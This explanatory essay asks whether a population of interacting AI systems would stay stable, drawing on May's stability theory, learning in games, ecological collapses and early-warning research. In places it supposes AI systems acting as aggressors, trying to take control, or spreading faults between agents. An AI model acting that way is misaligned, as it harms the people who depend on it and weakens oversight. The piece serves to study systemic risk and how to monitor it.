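- Rivals unite against an aggressor early enough, and do not join it or wait for others to act. Experiments with groups of AI agents can measure how often they do.
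- Cooperation among AIs extends to people who have little to offer in return. Evidence that AIs cooperate with each other is not enough to establish this.
- Serving human interests costs an AI little, or earns it something. If it carries a steady cost, selection works against people unless someone changes the incentives.
- Local failures stay local as the number of AIs and the connections between them grow. Mathematics can show when this should happen, and records of ecosystems and markets can show when it did.
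- Systems watched from their start settle into balance without help more often than they collapse or lose many of their members.
- Controllers notice trouble in time, act competently and do not abuse their position. Comparisons of managed systems with similar unmanaged ones can show whether steering did better than leaving things alone.

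## What mathematics says about large systems of interacting parts

In 1970 Mark Gardner and Ross Ashby simulated randomly connected systems of 4, 7 and 10 variables. Most of the systems were stable when few variables affected each other, but they became unstable quite suddenly as the connections multiplied. This contradicted what many ecologists had thought in the 1950s and 1960s, that complicated ecosystems were more stable than simple ones because a species that lost one source of food could turn to others. In 1972 Robert May worked out the point at which large systems become unstable. His result bears on whether failures would stay local as AIs become more numerous and more connected.

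### May's condition

Suppose a system of n parts is in equilibrium, and something disturbs it slightly. Let x_i be the distance of part i from its equilibrium value. For small disturbances,

dx_i/dt = −d x_i + (the sum over all other parts j of a_ij x_j)

Here d is self-limitation, the rate at which a part would return to its equilibrium value if nothing else affected it, and a_ij is the effect of part j on part i. May chose these effects at random, drawing a share C of them from a distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ and setting the rest to zero.

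Two parts that are each stable alone can be unstable together. Suppose each part, left alone, returns to equilibrium at a rate d times its displacement, and each also pushes the other in the direction of its own displacement with strength a. If both start at the same displacement x, then x changes at the rate (a − d)x, so the disturbance dies away if a is less than d and grows if a is greater.

In a large system, each part receives about nC pushes. If all the parts are displaced by about the same amount u, each push has a typical size of σu. The pushes have random signs and partly cancel, so their total is typically only √(nC) times as large as one push. (In the same way, 100 coin tosses typically produce a surplus of about 10 heads or 10 tails.) The part's own tendency to return has size du. It outweighs the pushes if

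d > σ√(nC).

This argument gives the right size for the threshold, but it doesn't rule out a combination of displacements that grows anyway. To check for one, mathematicians use eigenvalues, which describe how fast particular patterns of displacement grow, shrink or oscillate while keeping their shape. *Random matrix theory* (Baron, 2026) derives that the eigenvalues of a large random system fill a disc with centre −d and radius σ√(nC), on a plane whose horizontal axis is the rate of growth. If the whole disc lies to the left of zero, every pattern dies away. If part of it lies to the right, at least one pattern grows, however small the initial disturbance.

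The table uses d = 1, σ = 0.2 and C = 0.25. Its last column includes a correction, introduced later, for the way effects come in pairs.

| Number of parts, n | σ√(nC) | Slowest-fading or fastest-growing pattern | σ√(nC) halved (ρ = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.71 | shrinks at a rate of 0.29 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 1.00 | neither grows nor shrinks | 0.50 |
| 200 | 1.41 | grows at a rate of 0.41 | 0.71 |

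With 200 parts, the fastest-growing pattern doubles about every 1.7 units of time, even though each part limits itself as strongly as before and no connection has become stronger. Someone who tested AI systems one at a time, or in groups of fifty, could find nothing wrong and still release an unstable population.

May's result started a long dispute, because forests and reefs contain thousands of interacting species yet persist. The Allesina Lab, a group of theoretical ecologists, describes it as fierce and still unsettled. Researchers have since mostly looked for features of real systems that random ones lack.

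### Connections that raise or lower the threshold

May's condition depends on the system's size only through nC, the average number of parts that affect any one part. If each part has twelve connections, the right-hand side is about 0.69 whether the system has 50 parts or 5,000. So a million AIs that each deal with a dozen others might be about as stable as fifty AIs that each do the same. Baron cautions that the formula is less accurate when each part is connected to only a tiny fraction of the system, but the number of connections per part still matters more than the number of parts.

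An uneven spread of connections makes a system less likely to be stable. In Baron's version of the condition, the right-hand side becomes σ√(k(1 + s²)), where k is the average number of connections and s² is their variance divided by k². Suppose one part in a hundred has 180 connections and the rest have about ten. The average is still twelve, but s² is now about 2, and the right-hand side rises from 0.69 to 1.2. With d = 1, the system is no longer stable. A few AI models or payment platforms that everyone uses would have this effect.

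*Stability of large dynamical systems using Gershgorin Disc Theorem* (Patil and Meena, 2026) also found, in simulated networks of 2,000 nodes, that the most connected node strongly influences stability. The theorem guarantees that a system is stable if every part's self-limitation exceeds the combined size of all the effects on it, whatever their signs. In the example with 100 parts, an average part receives 25 effects with an average size of 0.16 (if they follow a normal distribution), which add up to 4. Guaranteeing stability for every possible arrangement would therefore require at least four times the self-limitation that a typical random arrangement needs.

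The effects in May's model also have no relation to each other: if one part helps another, the other is equally likely to help or harm it. Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, worked out what happens when the two effects in a pair are related. With ρ as the correlation between them, the condition becomes

d > σ√(nC)(1 + ρ).

If ρ is −0.5, the right-hand side halves, and the system of 200 parts is stable with room to spare.

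More rabbits lead to more foxes, and more foxes lead to fewer rabbits, so each population's response counteracts a change in the other. An AI that detects fraud and the fraudsters it targets could form a similar pair if more fraud led to a larger budget for the detector. Between two competitors or two partners, a change reinforces itself instead. One partner's success, for example, helps the other, which then helps the first in return.

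Allesina and Tang calculated how large each kind of system can be before it loses stability. These figures are for d = 1, σ = 0.5 and C = 0.1. The simulated figure is the largest size at which at least half of 1,000 random systems were stable.

| Pairs of effects | Largest stable system, by formula | In simulation |
|---|---|---|
| One helps, the other harms (predator and prey) | 302 | 314 |
| Unrelated (May's case) | 40 | 50 |
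| Half mutual help, half mutual harm | 14 | 17 |
| All mutual harm (competition) | 15 | 17 |
| All mutual help | 15 | 16 |

The low figure for mutual help counts against the argument that trade would stabilise a world of AIs. Trade may well remove the motive to attack, but it also makes each party depend on the others' success, so a setback for one hurts its partners too. Because these effects all have the same sign, they no longer cancel, and their total grows in proportion to n rather than to its square root. If every effect in the earlier example were positive, the system would lose stability above 26 parts instead of 100.

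Even a slight common push can make the system unstable. Suppose the effects still vary with σ = 0.2 but average 0.05 instead of zero. With 90 parts, σ√(nC) is 0.95, so May's condition holds. But the common push adds up to 90 × 0.25 × 0.05, or 1.13, which exceeds d. Baron shows that the parts move in a complicated, oscillating way when May's condition fails, but move away from equilibrium together when the common push is too strong. AIs that share a model or training data could create such a push by responding to each other's moves in the same direction, as when each sells because the others are selling.

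Dividing a system into separate groups can make it more stable, but mainly when the groups are small. In May's example, twelve species with 15 per cent of the possible connections are almost never stable. Arranged as three separate groups of four, with 45 per cent of the possible connections inside each group, they are stable 35 per cent of the time. Each species has the same average number of connections in both arrangements (12 × 0.15 = 4 × 0.45 = 1.8), so the formula for large systems gives the same result for both. The improvement comes from chance, because a small group is more likely to get a harmless set of connections. Large groups would gain little stability this way, although separation would still keep a collapse in one group from spreading to the others.

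Other intuitions about structure have proved wrong. Allesina and Tang found that giving a predator–prey system the layered structure of a real food web made it less stable than connecting the same pairs at random. Many weak connections also made predator–prey systems less stable, though ecologists had expected the opposite. A designer therefore can't assume that copying an arrangement from nature will make a system more stable.

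### From whether systems fail to which structures hold

In the short theoretical paper *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, Thorne (2026) replaces May's question by asking which structures allow a system to stay stable as it grows. May's method describes what typically happens in a large collection of random systems, while Thorne's applies to a single system whose connections are known.

The method is to find a single measure of total disturbance that always shrinks. If there is one, the system must return to equilibrium. The simplest candidate is the sum of the squared displacements. Take a pair in which one part gains 0.9 from the other and reduces it by 0.7. Thorne splits these effects into an exchange of 0.8, half their sum, and an imbalance of 0.1, half their difference. The exchange moves disturbance from one part to the other without changing the total, so only the imbalance can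 make the total grow. By this test, a system is stable if its combined imbalances are too weak to overcome the self-limitation of the part that limits itself least.

Very strong connections are therefore harmless if they balance. Thorne's method also works when parts limit themselves to different degrees, and it can give a lower bound on how fast the system recovers. Thorne calls this speed "resilience", in Holling's engineering sense.

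For AI, this suggests standing rules that keep exchanges balanced, such as charging an AI for the costs it imposes on others. But whoever applied the test would need to know the strength of every connection and repeat the test whenever the connections changed.

### What the condition leaves out

May's condition applies only to very small disturbances. A system can satisfy it and still have a narrow basin of attraction, as the clear lake does shortly before it turns murky. The condition therefore does not measure the largest shock a world of AIs could absorb.

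May's stability condition also assumes that the system has an equilibrium. May never specified what kind of ecosystem would produce his random effects, and Allesina and Tang note that natural systems may spend most of their time far from any steady state. If a world of AIs has no equilibrium, the condition does not apply to it.

A system that fails the condition does not necessarily collapse. A disturbance may grow at first and then level off, leaving the system fluctuating within limits indefinitely. Holling's budworm forest persisted in this way.

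Finally, the model assumes a fixed set of parts, whereas in nature species disappear, and those that remain may be stable together. Baron describes a standard model of competing populations in which the right-hand side of the condition is multiplied by √φ, where φ is the share of species that survive. For the 200-part system in the table, the survivors could be stable only if about half of the species or more had vanished. An ecosystem, or a world of AIs, might become stable by losing enough members. This would be self-stabilisation of a kind, but the mathematics does not guarantee that any particular member, human or AI, would survive.

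### The prediction in a laboratory

In 2022, Jiliang Hu and colleagues tested this body of theory with communities of 2 to 48 species of bacteria. According to MIT News' *What drives ecosystems to instability?*, they varied the number of species they put together, and they strengthened the interactions by supplying more food. With more food, the populations grew larger and changed their surroundings more, for example by making them more acidic.

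The communities passed through three phases, as the theory had predicted. With few species and weak interactions, all the species survived at steady levels. With more species or stronger interactions, some species died out and the rest settled down. With further increases, the populations kept fluctuating. Some species still died out in this last phase, but a larger share tended to survive than in the second.

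This is good evidence that the number and strength of interactions can predict a real community's behaviour, even without knowing which species affect which. It also shows that abundance can destabilise a system, since the researchers reached the fluctuating phase by adding food. However, bacteria don't plan, bargain or try to take control. Hu, Barbier and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Collective dynamical regimes predict invasion success and impacts in microbial communities*, that fluctuating communities were more diverse than stable ones and easier for new species to invade. A fluctuating population of AIs might similarly be easier for new systems to enter, both better ones and dangerous ones.

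A healthy system can be closer to instability than an unhealthy one. Calvo, Roig and colleagues (2026), in *Microbiome association diversity reflects proximity to the edge of instability*, estimated how close communities of gut bacteria are to a threshold much like May's. The communities of healthy people were closer to instability than those of people with illnesses such as Crohn's disease and colorectal cancer. They inferred this indirectly, from how strongly the numbers of different bacteria rise and fall together. In their model, this is due entirely to interactions between the bacteria, although a shared influence such as diet could also cause it. The result is still a reason not to treat distance from instability as the only goal.

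### Parts that learn

AI systems change their behaviour in response to each other. Economists and computer scientists have studied this as learning in games, where they usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one if players can randomize their moves, but this does not guarantee that players who learn as they play will reach one.

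The economist Herbert Scarf gave a simple example of failure in 1960. Three traders each own one unit of a different good. The first wants equal amounts of goods 1 and 2, the second of goods 2 and 3, and the third of goods 3 and 1. The price of a good rises when traders want more of it than exists and falls when they want less, at a rate equal to the gap. The market is in equilibrium when all three prices are equal.

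Under this rule, the sum of the squares of the three prices never changes, and neither does their product. If the prices start at 1, 1 and 2, the sum of their squares stays at 6 and their product stays at 2. The market is in equilibrium only when the prices are equal, and three equal prices whose squares sum to 6 would each be √2, with a product of about 2.83. The market therefore never reaches equilibrium. Its prices go round the same loop for ever, even though each price rises when demand exceeds supply and falls when supply exceeds demand.

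In May's terms, Scarf's market lacks self-limitation. A rise in a good's price normally reduces demand for it, but in this market the rise also makes the good's owner richer, and the owner buys more of it. Near equilibrium these two effects cancel exactly, so d is zero. The effects between any two goods are equal and opposite, which is the most stabilising arrangement possible. Without self-limitation, however, this arrangement can keep disturbances from growing but cannot make them shrink.

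In 2003, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved a much more general result about learners who can see what the others do but not what they want, and who adjust smoothly according to a fixed rule. No such rule leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games that have only one equilibrium.

The proof uses three players in a ring, each with two possible actions. Each player's best action depends only on what the next player does, and in equilibrium each chooses both actions equally often. When the next player is doing this, a player does equally well with any mix of actions. Whatever mix the player is using could be part of an equilibrium if the other players wanted different things, so a rule that doesn't depend on what the others want must leave that mix unchanged. The rule therefore doesn't pull the player towards its own equilibrium mix, and d is again zero. In any system,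 the eigenvalues add up to the sum of −d over its parts, which here is zero. They can't all be negative, so some disturbance doesn't die away and, except in a degenerate case, at least one grows.

Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2006 that learners can get round this by searching at random and stopping when nobody wants to change strategy. But the search may take far too long. In 2010 Hart and Yishay Mansour proved that the communication needed to reach a Nash equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players, if each starts knowing only its own payoffs.

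AIs that can read each other's code might know each other's aims, which would remove the restriction the 2003 proof relies on, but that still wouldn't guarantee that they reach an equilibrium. Jason Milionis, Christos Papadimitriou and colleagues proved in 2023 that for some games, no continuous rule of behaviour leads to Nash equilibria from every starting point, even if the rule uses full knowledge of the game. Those games are rare special cases. The researchers also proved that for a broader set of games, which a random draw has some chance of producing, no such rule always leads even to approximate equilibria, if the approximation has to be close enough.

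These theorems show that failures exist, but not how common they are. In 2013, Tobias Galla and Doyne Farmer studied this question by randomly generating two-player games with many possible moves for each player. Their learners favoured moves that had worked well and gradually forgot old results. Learners that forgot quickly settled into one stable pattern. Those with long memories and similar interests could settle into any of a great many stable patterns, depending on chance. Those with long memories and conflicting interests often behaved chaotically, with quiet periods and sudden bursts of change like those in financial markets.

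Forgetting acts much like self-limitation in these games, because it pulls a learner back towards trying all moves equally. Long memory helps AIs to punish cheats and so to cooperate, but it can also make it harder for their joint behaviour to settle. In 2018 James Sanders, Farmer and Galla extended the analysis to more players and found that the range of settings in which learning reaches a stable state shrank towards nothing as the number of players grew. Both studies used random payoffs, however, whereas people usually design markets and institutions with some structure.

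### Where learning does settle

Several kinds of structure do make learners settle. One is a potential game, in which any change that benefits the player making it also raises a single common score. Suppose 100 drivers choose between two identical roads, and travel time rises with traffic. If 60 are on one road and 40 on the other, a driver who moves to the emptier road saves time and makes the traffic more even, which raises the score. The score can't keep rising because there are finitely many arrangements, so drivers who switch one at a time, and only to save time, must eventually stop, with the roads about equally full.

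Learning also settles in games that players can solve by repeatedly ruling out moves that are worse whatever the others do. In supermodular games, where more effort by one player makes more effort worthwhile for the others, sensible learners end up somewhere between the lowest and highest equilibrium. If there is only one equilibrium, they reach it. Learning also settles when each player's own choice affects its incentives strongly enough to outweigh the influence of everyone else, a condition similar to May's. For markets, Kenneth Arrow, Henry Block and Leonid Hurwicz proved in 1959 that prices settle if a rise in the price of any good increases demand for every other good. Scarf's example doesn't meet this condition because his traders want goods in pairs.

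In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of past play approaches equilibrium under many learning rules, though the players' current choices may keep cycling. A weaker result holds in every game if the players avoid regret, meaning that each does about as well over time as if they had stuck to the best single move in hindsight. Their record of joint play then approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern in which no player would have gained by committing to one fixed move in advance. This result also describes averages, so day-to-day behaviour may never settle.

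A system that reaches equilibrium does not necessarily produce a good result. In the cheating game from the argument about trade, if the two AIs choose again each round without responding to each other's past behaviour, cheating always gives a higher payoff than cooperating. Their learning reliably settles on cheating, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both cooperated. In 2011, Robert Kleinberg, Katrina Ligett and colleagues described games in which learners that cycle for ever do far better in total than they would in equilibrium. Someone who designs rules for AI markets would therefore have to choose a good equilibrium as well as make sure that there is one.

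### The same terms among AI systems

May's condition can at least show what someone would have to measure before claiming that a population of AIs is stable.

| Term | What it would mean among AI systems | State of measurement |
|---|---|---|
| d, self-limitation | How fast an AI's behaviour or share of resources returns to normal when something disturbs that AI alone | Not measured in AIs in use |
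| n, number of parts | How many AIs act separately | Easy to count on one platform, but copies of one model may behave as a single part |
| C, share of connected pairs | How often one AI's actions affect another | Messages and payments leave records; effects through prices and shared resources are harder to trace |
| σ, strength of effects | How much one AI's change alters what another does | Not measured in AIs in use |
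| ρ, relation within pairs | Whether an AI that gains from another also helps it or harms it | Not measured in AIs in use |
| Average effect | Whether AIs push each other in the same direction | Partly visible in experiments on small groups |

Self-limitation matters most, because connections can't make up for its absence. The eigenvalues add up to minus the sum of the parts' d values, so a system whose parts have no self-limitation on average cannot return from every small disturbance. An AI whose lead brings it resources that extend that lead has a negative d unless something offsets the effect. Spending caps and rising costs could offset it. So could rivals who respond at once to the AI's growth, because their response then depends directly on its size and counts towards its d. The claim that a coalition would stop a leader therefore depends partly on rivals responding strongly and quickly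 enough to make d positive.

Researchers have begun to apply such thresholds to AI. *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance* (Nagaraj, 2026) models a company whose AI models keep adapting while sharing a training signal. Each model tends to return to a validated state (self-limitation) and also adjusts to offset its neighbours' departures from a common target (coupling). The group becomes unstable when the coupling is too strong. With five models and a self-limitation of 0.10, the coupling threshold is 0.40 if all the models are connected to each other, 0.124 if they form a ring, and 0.10 if four are each connected only to a central fifth.

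The central arrangement does worst because its corrections reinforce each other. If the central model drifts upwards, the other four move down to compensate, which pushes the central model further up. When all five are connected, each has neighbours on both sides of the target, and their pushes largely cancel. Nagaraj warns that a company could check every model separately, find each within its limits, and still miss the group's drift.

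In the fully connected case, the threshold rises with the number of models, reaching 1.0 for eleven. This differs from May's result because Nagaraj fixes the total influence on each model, so each connection weakens as models are added, while May kept the strength of each connection the same. Whether more AIs make a world less stable therefore depends partly on whether an AI with more contacts is influenced less by each one. Nagaraj presents the mathematical model as an idealisation. Its equations are linear, it assumes that all the AI models limit themselves equally, and its simulations check the algebra without testing any real AI.

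*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) considers AI agents in finance that respond to the average behaviour of the others. If each agent shifts its behaviour by a fraction λ of any change in that average, a shock that hits them all has 1/(1 − λ) times the effect it would have if they did not respond to each other. The effect is 2.5 times as large at λ = 0.6 and ten times at 0.9, and it grows without limit as λ approaches 1.

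The same paper describes a threshold for faults that spread from agent to agent. Let β be the average number of other agents to which one faulty agent passes its fault. Below β = 1, an outbreak dies out after reaching a negligible share of a large population. Above β = 1, the share S that a large outbreak reaches satisfies S = 1 − e^(−βS), which gives 31 per cent at β = 1.2 and 80 per cent at β = 2. Simulations with 4,000 agents matched this formula closely, but they assumed that a fault spreads equally well by every route. Free contact between agents can raise β above 1 even if nobody changes the technical systems they share. Keeping agents in separate environments helps, but the paper rates it as a weak control.

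A platform operator could estimate some of the missing numbers by changing one agent's instructions for an hour and then restoring them. The time the agent took to return to normal would indicate d, and the changes in the other agents' behaviour would indicate C, σ and the average effect. Repeating the test on each agent in many pairs would give ρ. But the estimates would describe the agents only on that day, and agents that learn would change the numbers as they adapted to each other.

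## Ecosystems that flipped from one state to another

May's condition applies to small disturbances around an equilibrium. The collapses people fear are large and can follow years in which nothing seemed wrong. Ecologists have tracked several such collapses from beginning to end, and in some cases they know whether the old state came back.

### Lakes, cod, reefs and kelp

Lake Apopka in Florida was clear until the 1940s, and underwater plants covered much of its bed. Then farmers drained the marshes on its northern shore and pumped phosphorus-rich water into the lake. By the usual account, a hurricane tore up many of the plants in 1947. The first recorded algal bloom came the same year, and the remaining plants soon disappeared. Researchers disagree about how much the hurricane mattered, since the phosphorus alone might have been enough to cause the change.

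*Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) describes several feedbacks that keep such a lake murky. Too little light reaches the bottom for plants to grow. Without plants, waves and feeding fish stir up the mud, and the tiny animals that eat algae have nowhere to hide from the fish. Florida bought out most of the farms in the late 1990s, but plants have returned slowly and only to parts of the lake.

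Underwater plants can need much clearer water to recover than they needed to survive. *Integrating water depth to predict the threshold of collapse and recovery* (2025) reports that plants in one group of lakes collapsed when the water's transparency fell to 6 per cent of its depth, and recovered only when it reached 53 per cent. In water two metres deep, the plants would vanish when visibility fell to 12 centimetres and return when it rose to just over a metre.

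Cod off Newfoundland and Labrador supported a fishery for centuries, with catches that rarely exceeded 300,000 tonnes a year. Factory trawlers from Europe raised the catch to about 800,000 tonnes in 1968. Canada excluded most foreign ships in 1977 but then expanded its own fleet. As the cod dwindled, they gathered in fewer, denser shoals, so trawlers still caught plenty per hour and scientists overestimated how many were left. Around 1990, unusually cold water coincided with heavy fishing, and the stock fell to about 1 per cent of its former size. Canada closed the fishery in July 1992, and about 30,000 people lost their work.

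The cod did not recover quickly. Capelin, the small fish they mainly ate, had also collapsed. On the Scotian Shelf, farther south, small fish multiplied after the cod there disappeared, and probably ate cod eggs and larvae. Biologists still argue about how much these changes slowed recovery compared with seals and continued fishing. Canada reopened a commercial fishery in 2024, after 32 years, with a limit of 18,000 tonnes.

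Fish and sea urchins kept algae down on Jamaica's coral reefs. By the 1960s, fishing had removed most of the larger algae-eating fish, with little visible effect, because the long-spined sea urchin ate the algae instead. Hurricane Allen smashed much of the coral in 1980, and the coral began to grow back. In 1983, a disease killed nearly all the urchins. Terry Hughes reported in 1994 that, since the late 1970s, coral cover had fallen from 52 per cent of the seabed to 3 per cent, while algae had spread from 4 per cent to 92 per cent.

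Algae take up the space where young corals would settle, and they trap sediment. Rocha and colleagues add a regional feedback: once many reefs have changed, too few coral larvae arrive to restart any of them. At least one Jamaican reef had regained much of its coral by 2004, but most Caribbean reefs have not recovered, and another disease struck the urchins in 2022. AI systems could lose their safeguards in the same way. If several unrelated models check other systems' work and all but one fall out of use, nothing seems to change until someone finds a flaw in the last one.

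Along the North Pacific coast, hunters killed almost all the sea otters for their fur between the 1740s and 1911. Otters eat sea urchins, and without otters the urchins grazed kelp forests down to bare rock. In the 1970s, James Estes and John Palmisano compared islands in the Aleutians and found kelp where otters had returned and bare rock where they had not. The bare state lasts because urchins can survive for years on very little food and eat young kelp as it sprouts. Scott Ling and colleagues calculated in 2015 that it can take about ten times as many urchins, by weight, to destroy a kelp forest as to stop it growing back.

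Kelp is nevertheless the clearest case of reversal. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues report in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) that removing urchins and supporting their predators has helped to restore it. But the recovery lasts only while the predators remain. Otter numbers in the Aleutians crashed in the 1990s, probably because killer whales began eating them, and the urchins took over again.

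### Powerful newcomers

In the 1950s and early 1960s, officials in British East Africa released Nile perch, which can grow to two metres, into Lake Victoria. They hoped the perch would eat the lake's small, bony fish and provide a more valuable catch. The lake had about 500 species of cichlids, most of which lived nowhere else. The perch stayed uncommon for about two decades. Its numbers rose sharply around 1980, and within about ten years perhaps 200 cichlid species had vanished.

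Fishing had already reduced the number of cichlids, and run-off from farms and towns was making the lake murkier. One explanation for the long delay is that cichlids ate young perch or competed with them for food. As cichlids became rarer, more young perch would have survived to eat the remaining cichlids. Heavy fishing of the perch has since allowed some cichlid species to recover, but others are extinct.

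Some people gained from the change. The lake's total catch rose several-fold, and perch became a major export. But the factories that exported the fillets took trade away from many local women who had processed and sold the smaller fish. The new state has lasted for decades, and whether it was an improvement depends on whose interests count.

The brown tree snake reached Guam soon after the Second World War, probably in military cargo. Nothing had weakened the forest beforehand, but its birds had never lived with a predator like this one. By the late 1980s, ten of the twelve native forest bird species had disappeared from the island. Biologists had suspected disease or pesticides, and Julie Savidge's evidence against the snake appeared only in 1987, when most of the birds were already gone. Predators usually starve as their prey becomes rare, but the snake could live on small lizards that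 breed quickly. It remains on Guam, and most of the birds have not returned.

A new AI system would resemble the snake if it could do something that nothing around it had ever faced. Evidence that a population of AIs was stable before the new system arrived would give little assurance that it would remain stable, because a newcomer adds connections that did not exist when anyone tested the population. The snake also shows that an aggressor can destroy others without depending on them for its own survival.

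Most introduced species do no such damage. A rough rule among biologists is that about one in ten establishes itself and about one in ten of those becomes a pest, though the rates seem to be much higher for mammals, birds and fish. If developers released thousands of new AI systems a year, even one in a hundred being harmful would mean many harmful systems.

### Three routes to a shift

In the lake model, the clear state disappears when the inflow of nutrients crosses a threshold. Hastings and colleagues describe several other ways a system can shift, most of which involve random shocks or the speed of change.

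A shock can push a system out of its basin while conditions stay the same. The asteroid that struck the Earth about 66 million years ago is an extreme example. Smaller shocks can also do this if one arrives before the system has recovered from the last. For a steady stream of small random pushes, the average wait for a shift is roughly proportional to e^(2B/σ²), where B is the height of the barrier around the current state and σ is the strength of the pushes. If 2B/σ² is 10, this factor is about 22,000. If the pushes become 50% stronger, it falls to about 85, making the average wait about 260 times shorter. A state that looked permanent can therefore become short-lived just because its surroundings have become more turbulent. The formula doesn't apply where very large pushes are fairly common, because a single one can carry the system over the barrier at any time.

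Conditions can also change too fast for a system to follow, even if a good stable state exists the whole time. Suppose that this state keeps moving, as the best place for a forest moves north in a warming climate. Let L be the distance by which the system lags behind, and suppose it catches up at speed L(1 − L). A small lag produces a proportionate response. A large lag weakens the response, as when a forest has lost so many trees that it produces few seeds, and beyond L = 1 the system moves further away. If the stable state moves at rate r, the lag changes at the rate

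dL/dt = r − L(1 − L).

The system catches up fastest at L = 0.5, where its speed is 0.25. If r is less than 0.25, the lag settles at a fixed size, and the system can keep following no matter how far conditions move. If r is 0.30, the lag keeps growing and passes 1 after about 10 units of time, when the stable state has moved about 3 units. If r is 0.24, the system can follow the stable state over the same 3 units, and even over 300.

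| Rate of change, r | Lag at which the system settles | Sudden extra lag that would tip it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.24 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.30 | none | none needed |

If conditions stopped changing at any moment, the system would still have a stable state, with as wide a basin as ever. Yet fast change reduces resilience even below the critical rate, as the last column shows. Hastings and colleagues note that random noise therefore lowers the rate of change at which a system tips.

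Slowing the change in conditions early enough can keep the system from shifting. In the example with r = 0.30, the system recovers if conditions stop changing before the lag reaches 1. A system can also cross a threshold briefly without shifting if conditions return quickly compared with how fast the system responds.

The evidence that the speed of change alone can flip an ecosystem comes mostly from models, though Hastings and colleagues also cite work on bacterial communities and plankton blooms. In one well-known model, microbes in peat soil give off heat as they break down the peat. This heat escapes if the air warms slowly, but if the air warms quickly, the soil can heat up out of control at an air temperature it would have tolerated after gradual warming. None of the collapses in lakes, fisheries or reefs was clearly due to speed alone.

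This route may still matter most for a world of many AIs. Courts, regulators and the AIs that check other AIs might be able to adapt to any given level of AI capability within a few years. If capability rises faster than they adapt, they could fail at a level they would have coped with had it arrived later. A good balance could therefore exist at every stage, and the world could still fall out of it. The remedy would be to limit how fast capability rises, which doesn't require a permanent cap on its level. Nobody has measured the critical rate for human institutions, so the safe pace is unknown.

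One shift can also trigger another. Hastings and colleagues warn that a series of shifts can look as if each caused the next when all of them were responses to the same outside pressure. Their example is the Arab Spring of 2010–2011, when protests spread from country to country, skipping some, while food prices were rising across the region. If AI systems failed one after another, cutting the connections between them would help only if the failures were spreading through those connections.

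### Warning signs and their test

Near a threshold, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Each day's measurement then resembles the previous day's more closely, and the effects of disturbances accumulate. If a system returns to equilibrium at a rate of 1.0 per day, 37 per cent of a disturbance is left after one day. At a rate of 0.1, 90 per cent is left, and the same daily shocks produce nearly five times as much variance. In principle, an observer could notice these changes without knowing where the threshold is.

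Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tested the idea on an entire lake, using two small neighbouring lakes in the Upper Peninsula of Michigan. Seekell (2023), a member of the team, also described the lakes in a prize essay. Peter Lake held many small fish and only 39 adult largemouth bass, which eat small fish. The team added 12 bass in July 2008 and 30 more in June and July 2009. They left the other lake, where bass already dominated, alone as a reference, because a change in both lakes would point to the weather or some other outside cause.

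The bass bred, and by late August 2009 Peter Lake had about 1,300 young bass. The lake's other small fish hid near the shore, formed shoals and declined in number. This allowed larger water fleas, which eat more algae, to multiply. Floating sensors measured chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, every five minutes. For much of 2009 and the first half of 2010, chlorophyll varied more in Peter Lake than in the reference lake, and for long periods it barely recovered from disturbances. By mid-August 2010, more than a year after these warning signs appeared, the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of algae.

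The warning came later than the lead time suggests, because the lead time is measured to the end of the transition. The signs appeared when the food web was already changing, and the experiment did not test whether the change could still be reversed. Carpenter and colleagues also made detection as easy as they could by applying pressure slowly, measuring constantly and using a second lake for comparison. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, the method needs intense, continuous monitoring. A world of AIs would also have no undisturbed equivalent to compare it with.

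Michael Pace's team later tested reversal by gradually adding nutrients to a lake and stopping when the warning signs crossed limits set in advance. The algae soon declined, while a lake that continued to receive nutrients had a large bloom. According to the University of Virginia, the warning came more than two weeks before the bloom. This is good evidence that active control can work if someone is watching the system, knows the cause and can remove it within two weeks.

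Warning signs do much worse on ordinary records. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) examined long plankton records from nine lakes, treating algae and the small animals that eat them separately. Only four of the 18 resulting series fitted a shift between two stable states. Most warning signs predicted these shifts no better than chance. The best group of methods classified 59 per cent of cases correctly in monthly data and 71 per cent in yearly data, with margins of error that included 50 per cent.

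One version of a machine-learning model flagged 92 per cent of the monthly series that were heading for a shift, but also 80 per cent of those that weren't. If one system in ten were heading for a shift, there would be about eight false alarms for every true one. An overseer might accept this if AI systems could be paused with little disruption, but could not if every pause stopped hospitals and payments.

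Slower recovery is also an ambiguous sign. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, note that it can precede smooth changes as well as abrupt ones, and that some systems recover faster as a shift approaches. Shifts caused by shocks or rapid change may come without any slowing. The best-tested warning signs are therefore least suited to the kind of shift that seems most relevant to AI. However, Hastings and colleagues describe promising early results from deep learning for such shifts.

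### How common are thresholds?

Famous collapses are a biased sample. *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data* (Hillebrand and colleagues, 2020) looked for thresholds in a much broader set of cases. It combined 36 sets of results from earlier meta-analyses (studies that pool the findings of many others), with 4,601 measurements of how natural communities responded to pressures such as warming, fertiliser and fishing. If thresholds were common, the responses should vary more once the pressure was strong enough to tip some communities, and they might form two separate clusters.

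The responses changed with the strength of the pressure in 23 of the 36 sets. The spread of the responses changed significantly in eight sets, but only three of those fitted a threshold: the effects of land use on mammals, of warming on corals and of fertiliser on the respiration of microbes. The responses did not form two clusters in any of the 36 sets. Even the weakest pressures sometimes produced more than fivefold changes. Hillebrand and colleagues concluded that managers should not expect thresholds to help them judge how much pressure is safe.

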